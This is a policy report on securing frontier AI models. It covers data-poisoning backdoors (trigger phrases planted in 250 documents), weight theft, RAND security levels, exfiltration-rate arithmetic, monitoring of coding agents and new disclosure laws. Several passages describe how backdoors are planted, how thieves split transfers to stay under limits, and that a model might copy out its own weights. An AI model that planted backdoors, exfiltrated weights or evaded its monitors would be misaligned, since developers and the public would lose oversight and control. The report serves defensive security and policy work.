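An attacker can change a model by tampering with its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments with 250 malicious documents, which UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran jointly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes these experiments, in which the researchers trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data.

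Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at all four sizes. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was tiny:

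250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, though the attacker would still have to get them past the developer's filters.

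Gibberish is convenient to test because researchers can measure it during pre-training, but it is fairly harmless and a user would notice it immediately. The team got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. In a separate fine-tuning test, they taught models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. That behaviour is closer to what a spy would want, but the attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor.

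The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages a particular kind of network. A rural utility that installs a covered frontier model should worry about that kind of behaviour, and nobody knows whether it would take 250 documents or 250,000 to plant it. The study is strong evidence that poisoning does not get harder as models grow, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but only weak evidence that anyone could make Heron act against its users.

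An intruder inside the company has more direct options, such as changing the training code, the system that assigns rewards or the weights file itself. The same break-in can allow both theft and tampering. RAND cites a 2010 report in *Wired* that hackers who got into Google had been able to alter its source code. Tampering can also lead to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a poisoned model could later leak a company's research methods when someone triggers it.

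### Research results worth stealing

Frontier models now produce discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, these weaknesses have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

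Because of these discoveries, the NSA urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics. It called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if very few people know how to exploit the weaknesses. The size of the threat would then depend on how well those people keep the secret.

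The companies have not named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, which secure most web traffic and card payments, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

A result like this may be easier to steal than a model, and more thieves could use it. It might fit in a few pages or in one researcher's memory, and a state could use it to read encrypted messages that it recorded years ago. Someone who stole the model's weights instead might be able to make the model find the result again. Secrecy can only protect the result for a while, because another laboratory may make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, but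 long-lived control equipment, such as a pump controller, could be exposed for much longer.

### The record of known thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. AI companies have suffered other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In 2026, criminals tried to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

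RAND, however, counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The two records probably differ because a leak by someone who was allowed to have a copy need not count as theft.

How much the lack of known thefts shows depends on whether a theft would have become public. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a certain kind of attacker has stolen a frontier model, and *q* the probability that the public would know by now if it had. If no theft has come to light, the probability falls to:

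*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Criminals would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, so *q* might be 90%, which lowers the probability to 9%. A state would keep quiet, so *q* might be 10%, which lowers the probability only to 47%.

The low figure for states is realistic. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence that no one has tampered with a model, because a well-made backdoor does nothing until someone uses it.

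The distillation campaigns are weak, indirect evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights of Claude or GPT. If they did, they would have less reason to buy subscriptions through resellers, and their models would probably not trail the American ones by several months. But this applies only to companies that publish models. An intelligence service that had stolen a model to help it break into foreign networks would have good reason not to share it with a company whose products everyone can examine.

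## Protecting the training run and the weights

The company training Heron cannot know whether anyone has already stolen a frontier model, and it cannot defend every asset against every attacker. RAND designed its five security levels to help developers decide which attackers to defend against. Each level matches one of the five classes of attacker, so a developer can pick the strongest attacker it wants to stop and look up the minimum measures that experts consider necessary.

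| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | What makes the next level harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A second login factor, access logs, weights mostly in a commercial cloud | Covering every system, with no blind spots |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests | Assuming that the attacker is an insider or has zero-days |
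| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, narrow interfaces to the weights, two-person approval, an insider programme | Moving critical protections from software into hardware |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, a security team of about 100 | Needing devices that nobody has built, and help from the state |
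| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that hold the weights | No higher level |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through any one layer, two layers would cut the chance to one in 100, four to one in 10,000 and eight to one in 100 million. Real layers are seldom that independent, because several may depend on the same administrator or operating system.

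RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, so a developer that has implemented every SL4 measure has not proved that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

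In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer can train a model on an isolated network but has to connect the finished product to its customers. RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that would store the weights and run the model but could not output the weights. Similar devices already protect the most valuable encryption keys, but RAND knew of none built for AI.

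RAND expected that reaching SL5 would also take help from the national security community. For example, a company cannot search classified files for a job applicant's contacts with a foreign intelligence service.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to close the gap. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft, which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated zones inside a network that has no outside connections.

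This network is for training, research and the company's internal use, so the draft mostly leaves aside RAND's hardest problem, serving customers. It assumes a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state attacker.

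Experts still want the device that RAND found to be missing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible projects by importance. They ranked hardware that protects a model while it runs fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, but that conflict bears more on the paper's support for audits than on these two items.

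### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs its own protection, so keeping fewer copies is usually the cheapest improvement. RAND's SL2 already bans storing weights on laptops. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on the SL5 draft, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held them, though she expected companies to scale this back. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central stores, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

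Most staff who work with a model don't need to read its weights. They can use an interface that accepts text and returns text, or accepts training signals and returns results. The security team has to examine each interface for ways to abuse it. For example, a function that returns a single weight could expose an entire model if someone called it two trillion times.

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some experts wanted access cut to the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals need full access to the weights, so a developer that strictly limits access has to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room.

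Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. In Anthropic's version, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's permission, which expires automatically. The method fails if the two people collude, if an intruder controls both of their computers, or if an older tool lets an engineer skip the check. RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect, so that an intruder cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

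It also fails when the second person stops paying attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has some evidence of this from a related check, in which employees approve commands before an AI coding agent runs them. The company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious one. Requests for the weights are rarer and more serious, which should help, but a colleague who has approved 200 honest requests may not read the next one closely.

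Insider programmes try to identify dishonest employees earlier. At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all staff, extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and an easy way to report concerns. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But a patient spy may show no warning signs, and heavy monitoring can drive away honest staff.

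Insider-threat programmes now need to cover AI agents too, and other AI models do much of the monitoring. In February, Anthropic had a supervising model check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. In one test, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

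Research methods need different protection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have proposed a separate set of five levels for them.

### Keeping intruders off the machines

A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It works only with the genuine site, so a thief who captures a password through a fake login page can't log in with it. An intruder can still take over a laptop after its owner has logged in, or steal the token that keeps a session open. Anthropic therefore makes its most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive requests that come from outside approved networks. A fast attacker can still make progress in an hour. One AI-assisted group went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

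An approved-software list blocks every program the company has not approved, including new malware that antivirus software does not yet recognise. That makes it a good defence against the Russian group whose AI agents kept rebuilding their tools to avoid detection. It does not help when an intruder uses programs already on the list, such as the system's own administration tools, or exploits a flaw in one of them. Anthropic claims only that its list, with its detection software, stops "less sophisticated malware" on company devices.

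A strict list is much harder to work with on the servers that hold weights. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a proper review, because they depend on so many other packages.

Separating networks prevents someone who breaks into the payroll system from simply moving on to the training cluster. Separation tends to weaken over time, because each team that needs to move data asks for a connection, and each connection is a possible route for an attacker. The most extreme form of separation is an air gap, where there is no network connection. Data, software updates and repair staff still have to get in, and RAND cites a review of 15 years of attempts by states to cross air gaps.

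### Encryption while the model runs

Developers can easily encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but the chips have to decrypt them to do any calculations. An intruder who controls the server may then be able to read the weights from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, generates the decryption key there and never releases it. Before a developer sends the weights, the processor proves cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved code. That code should be able to return the model's answers and nothing else. If the system works, even the cloud company's administrators cannot copy the weights.

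RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step in protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still saw gaps in March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks depend on a separate processor, which gives an attacker a second target. Manufacturers also don't promise to stop physical attacks. An attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. Chip designs take years to change, so a developer that wants better protection in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now.

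### How fast the weights can leave

Limits on outgoing data accept that an intruder may reach the weights and try to make removing them too slow. Suppose Heron has 2 trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, which makes a file of 2 terabytes. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry it away in under half an hour. If the company limits traffic leaving the cluster to 10 megabytes a second, the copy takes:

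2,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

Copying out about 2 terabytes of weights at 1 megabyte a second takes about 23 days. A security team might well miss an intruder for two days, but it has a decent chance of noticing one within three weeks.

These figures make the weights look safer than they are, because a thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND advises assuming that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, since models compressed this way still perform decently. That halves Heron to 1 terabyte. Many large models also consist of separate "experts" and use only some of them for any given request, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. The table compares the two limits with RAND's suggested limit for SL4, which allows data equal to at most about 5% of the size of the weights to leave each year. For Heron, that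 is 100 gigabytes a year, or 3.2 kilobytes a second.

| What the thief takes | At 10 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 2 TB | 2.3 days | 23 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy, 1 TB | 1.2 days | 12 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 250 GB | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 2.5 years |

A thief can get around limits and alarms by splitting the transfer across connections or over time. If the company limits each connection to 1 megabyte a second, a thief who opens ten can send 10 megabytes a second, so the limit has to apply to the total. If an alarm goes off at 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who sends 19 will have the 4-bit copy in less than eight weeks without setting it off. The company therefore needs to track total outgoing data over months as well as minutes.

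Serving customers makes the problem much worse. Suppose Heron's users receive a million tokens a second, or about 4 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would cut off most of the service. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would leave 6 megabytes a second spare, enough for a thief to take the 4-bit copy in 1.9 days. The SL4 limit would allow only about 800 tokens a second, enough for a few dozen conversations.

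RAND reports a "heated debate" about these limits, in which some experts called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, each side seems right about a different kind of system. A training cluster takes in huge amounts of data but has no customers and needs to send out little, so a tight limit would barely disrupt it. A popular product has to send data to its many users, so it can hardly have a tight limit. Data limits are therefore most useful before a model's release, when a stolen copy is also worth most.

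A fixed limit also needs revising as models change. For a completely isolated network at SL5, RAND suggests letting out no more than 50 gigabytes a month. That is 600 gigabytes a year, six times what the SL4 rule would allow for Heron. RAND relies on several people reviewing every transfer. Without that review, a 4-bit copy could leave within the limit in 20 months. If developers learn to build much smaller models with the same abilities, limits of this kind may stop working altogether.

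Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the bandwidth limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls all the software. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would also deny a rival the most useful material for distillation. But a bandwidth limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. RAND's higher security levels therefore include a ban on personal devices near the weights.

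In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. Applying them had already required the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders.

### Suppliers and tampering

A developer's defences also depend on the companies it buys from. At SL3, RAND wants every supplier with possible access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself. A frontier developer will struggle to check this for a chip maker or a large cloud company, which may be bigger and have other priorities. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and asks such partners for controls equivalent to its own. Thiergart and colleagues want links between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different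 manufacturers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the traffic.

For software, Anthropic uses SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how a program was built. RAND recommends its third level but calls it "far from a guarantee". The record shows which system built a program and from what source code, but it does not show whether that code was malicious or cover the other packages the program relies on.

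The developer also needs controls against tampering. The earliest in the process is a provenance record for the training data, which shows where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can use the record to find and remove everything from that source and work out which checkpoints were trained on it. The record won't identify a poisoned web page in advance.

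Under the SL5 draft, all outside data would first go to a separate holding area, where software would screen it and people would review what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The volume of data is also a problem. The largest model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents of the length used in the experiments. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would send reviewers 155,000 harmless documents, with at most 250 poisoned ones among them. An imperfect filter could still help. If it caught 90% of those 250, the remaining 25 would be well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor, although the attacker could respond by planting 2,500 so that 250 got through.

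Code is easier to protect than data. Anthropic requires engineers to cryptographically sign changes to the code that matters most to security, and some changes need extra reviews. A signature ties a change to someone's key, and any later alteration makes the signature invalid. RAND also recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all security software and frequently comparing the running versions with it. Neither measure shows that the approved code is harmless, and a thief with an engineer's signing key can produce valid signatures. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but gives an attacker another reviewer to fool. Thiergart and colleagues warn about inputs designed to fool AI reviewers.

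The Heron company can sign checkpoints in the same way. When the cluster saves one, the software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the fingerprint. Before anyone resumes training or releases the model, the software checks the file against the signed fingerprint. This detects an intruder's edits to the stored file but not poisoned data, because a model that learned a backdoor during training still gets a valid signature.

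Another weak point is the machine that turns source code into a working program. With reproducible builds, several people build the program separately from the same source and compare the results bit by bit. A difference means that someone may have tampered with one of the builds. This works for the training software but not for the training run, because repeating the run would cost about as much as the first one, and tiny differences in the order of calculations across thousands of chips usually produce slightly different weights. The company could instead repeat a short stretch between two signed checkpoints and check that the results are close, which would expose a crude change but might miss a subtle one.

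### What Anthropic promises, and against whom

Developers set out their security plans in published safety frameworks. In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised specific safeguards once a model reached certain abilities. It activated the set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. By then the company had added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

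Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is meant to stop fewer kinds of attacker than SL3. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal gangs, activists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. An angry researcher with legitimate access therefore falls outside ASL-3, whereas RAND expects SL3 to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic's two-person approval and data limits should still hinder such a researcher, but the company does not claim they would stop one.

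The exclusion of states matters even more, because they are the attackers most likely to want an unreleased model and to keep quiet about having it. In its February report, Anthropic said stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This is candid, and it makes clear to an official which attackers the company believes it can stop.

Anthropic changed its commitments the same month. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and fund ambitious security research. The policy includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as an industry recommendation, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing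 new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing RAND's verdict on SL5. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. RAND's verdict only partly supports this explanation, because RAND said that SL5 was impossible in 2024 but did not say so of SL4, the level Anthropic recommends to the industry. The stronger reason for not promising SL4 is probably its cost to a company whose rivals have not promised it either.

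Hacking is not one of the abilities that trigger stronger protection. The February report follows the policy's four categories of risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The ability to take over a power company's network would not by itself require better-guarded weights, although a model that capable might well cross one of the other thresholds.

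Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Similar frameworks can still be meant to stop different attackers, so an official comparing developers should first check which attackers each developer expects to keep out. A promise of "strong protection for model weights" that names no attacker is the weakest kind, because almost no theft would break it.

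### The cost

Lower levels of security impose a fairly light burden. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place with a reasonable burden on its operations. The burden rises steeply at SL4 and SL5, where the largest part is often slower research. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code would have to be tested and signed first. An engineer used to trying an idea in five minutes might wait hours or days. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that hurt productivity and collaboration.

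The buildings are expensive as well. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet its storage rules for SL4. The SL5 draft adds shielding against radio signals and double-door entrances, and bans almost all windows. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. Developers have to decide on these measures years before they know whether they will need them.

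Anthropic provides the best-documented recent case of a developer delaying training to improve security. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Because the delay served two purposes, six weeks is an upper estimate of how much of it was due to security.

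*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of such a lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay saves as much expected lead as it uses up if it makes theft about 12 to 23 percentage points less likely. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work, but the improvements should also protect later models, and a theft would also do harm unrelated to the race.

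Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish a developer for slowing down. A delay also costs much less than the measures at the top of RAND's scale. Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in protections that no single company can justify commercially, and a windowless data center built to withstand an attack that may never happen is probably one of them.

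## Which laws require developers to disclose their security

Anthropic's security promises began as voluntary, and the company could choose which attackers to mention. Large developers now have less choice. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act require them to give some account of their security whether or not anything has gone wrong, though the US Congress has passed no equivalent.

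### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

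SB 53 requires a large developer to publish on its website a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. One is how the developer protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This is most of what the law requires a developer to disclose about its security. The requirement covers tampering as well as theft, and employees as well as outsiders. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

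The developer must also follow its framework. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to do so or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, though there is an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a framework requires two people to approve any access to the weights, an engineer who skips the check could put the company in breach.

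New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, interpret this as requiring a more detailed framework in New York, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The contents listed in the statute include owners, addresses and contacts,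 but nothing about security.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027. A year later, they must also publish a framework and begin annual independent audits. The bill uses the same phrase about unreleased weights as California's law.

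Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate nationwide. That seems right for paperwork, but calling them a security standard is a stretch, since none sets a minimum level of protection.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" and for its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could pose across the EU. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, for any model deployed in the EU unless the EU AI Office grants a waiver. The Act sets no revenue threshold. It applies wherever the company is based,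 as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the safety and security chapter, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed.

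Under the Code, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, then puts measures in place to meet that goal. Kodama and Chen explain that the goal must cover at least outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy out its own weights. The Code does not name a security level such as RAND's SL3, but these attackers are close to the class that SL3 should stop. A sample framework that METR wrote in 2025 commits to at least SL3, a level METR chose itself. ALLAI's analysis of the Code (2025) lists the kinds of measure a signatory might need, including blocking unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased model parameters.

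Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover threats from employees who have access to systems that process the weights, and a Security Goal with the same exclusion would seem to fall short of the Code's minimum. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. A company that warns investors about pressure from foreign states would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect states to attack.

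The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act also allows fines. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models on the market before the duties began (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The EU postponed part of the AI Act in June 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues describe that delay as applying to "high-risk" AI systems, which come under separate rules.

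In the first four months there appears to have been no public fine, recall or finding about a developer's security. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the AI Office can question them in private. The office may also have too few people who can judge the answers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide.

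| Law | Who must disclose security | Security content | Who sees it | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | How the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering | The public, with redactions | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | The same, "in detail" | The public, with redactions | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
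| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | The public, with redactions; auditors see the full text | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Developers of models of at least 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, whatever their revenue | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure; for signatories, a Security Goal and measures to meet it | The AI Office, in full; the public gets a summary where necessary | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

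### What the public sees and what officials see

The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, but allow them to redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to anyone, so California officials normally see the same redacted version as the public. The state's attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. New York's new office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

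In California, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The summaries might describe a model that gets around its monitoring, but they don't have to explain how the company guards the model's weights.

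European officials see much more, though the public may see less. Under the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of adopting it. The framework includes estimates of when the company will have a model in a higher tier of risk, so officials can compare its planned defences with its own forecast. Developers must also submit a separate report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They can redact that report only where national security law requires it, as it might if the NSA had shared a classified test result. The public gets summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office now holds sensitive documents from several leading developers, which makes it a target as well.

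California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The executive order on covered frontier models leaves nondisclosure terms to negotiation, so a contract with such terms might override part of the developer's duty to publish under SB 53.

### Which weights the duties cover

All three state laws refer to "unreleased" weights, but none defines the word. It could mean only the weights of a model that is not yet on the market, or any weights the developer has not published, including those of a product that millions of people use through a website. Under the first reading, a developer would no longer have to describe how it protects a model once the model goes on sale, even though a stolen copy would still be months ahead of open-weight models.

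The broad reading is more plausible because each statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, and a company can do that while keeping the model's weights unreleased. A cautious developer would describe its protections before and after launch.

Article 55 avoids the problem by covering the model itself. It also covers the physical infrastructure, which the state laws don't mention. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends the protection along the "entire model lifecycle" where appropriate.

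The state-law phrase doesn't cover research methods, training code and data. It probably doesn't cover poisoned data either, because the developer's own authorised training run makes the change to the weights. The Code at least lists checking training data for poisoning or tampering as one way to study a model's risks.

### Describing a practice or meeting a standard

A large developer could satisfy the security item in SB 53 by accurately describing weak security. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Presumably, customers, journalists and rivals are expected to notice a poor framework and embarrass the company into improving it. That works less well for security than for most subjects, because a company is often allowed to redact the details that would show weakness.

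The penalties also give developers a reason to be vague, because the attorney general can check a promise to limit outgoing data to a stated rate much more easily than a promise of "industry-leading protection." Anthropic gave other reasons when it loosened its commitments in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the law had made precise promises riskier to retain.

A bill in the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The EU already has a standard of sorts, since it requires adequate protection regardless of what a developer's framework says. But signatories still set much of their own security target, and the AI Office has to decide whether they chose well.

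### Attacks that a person directs

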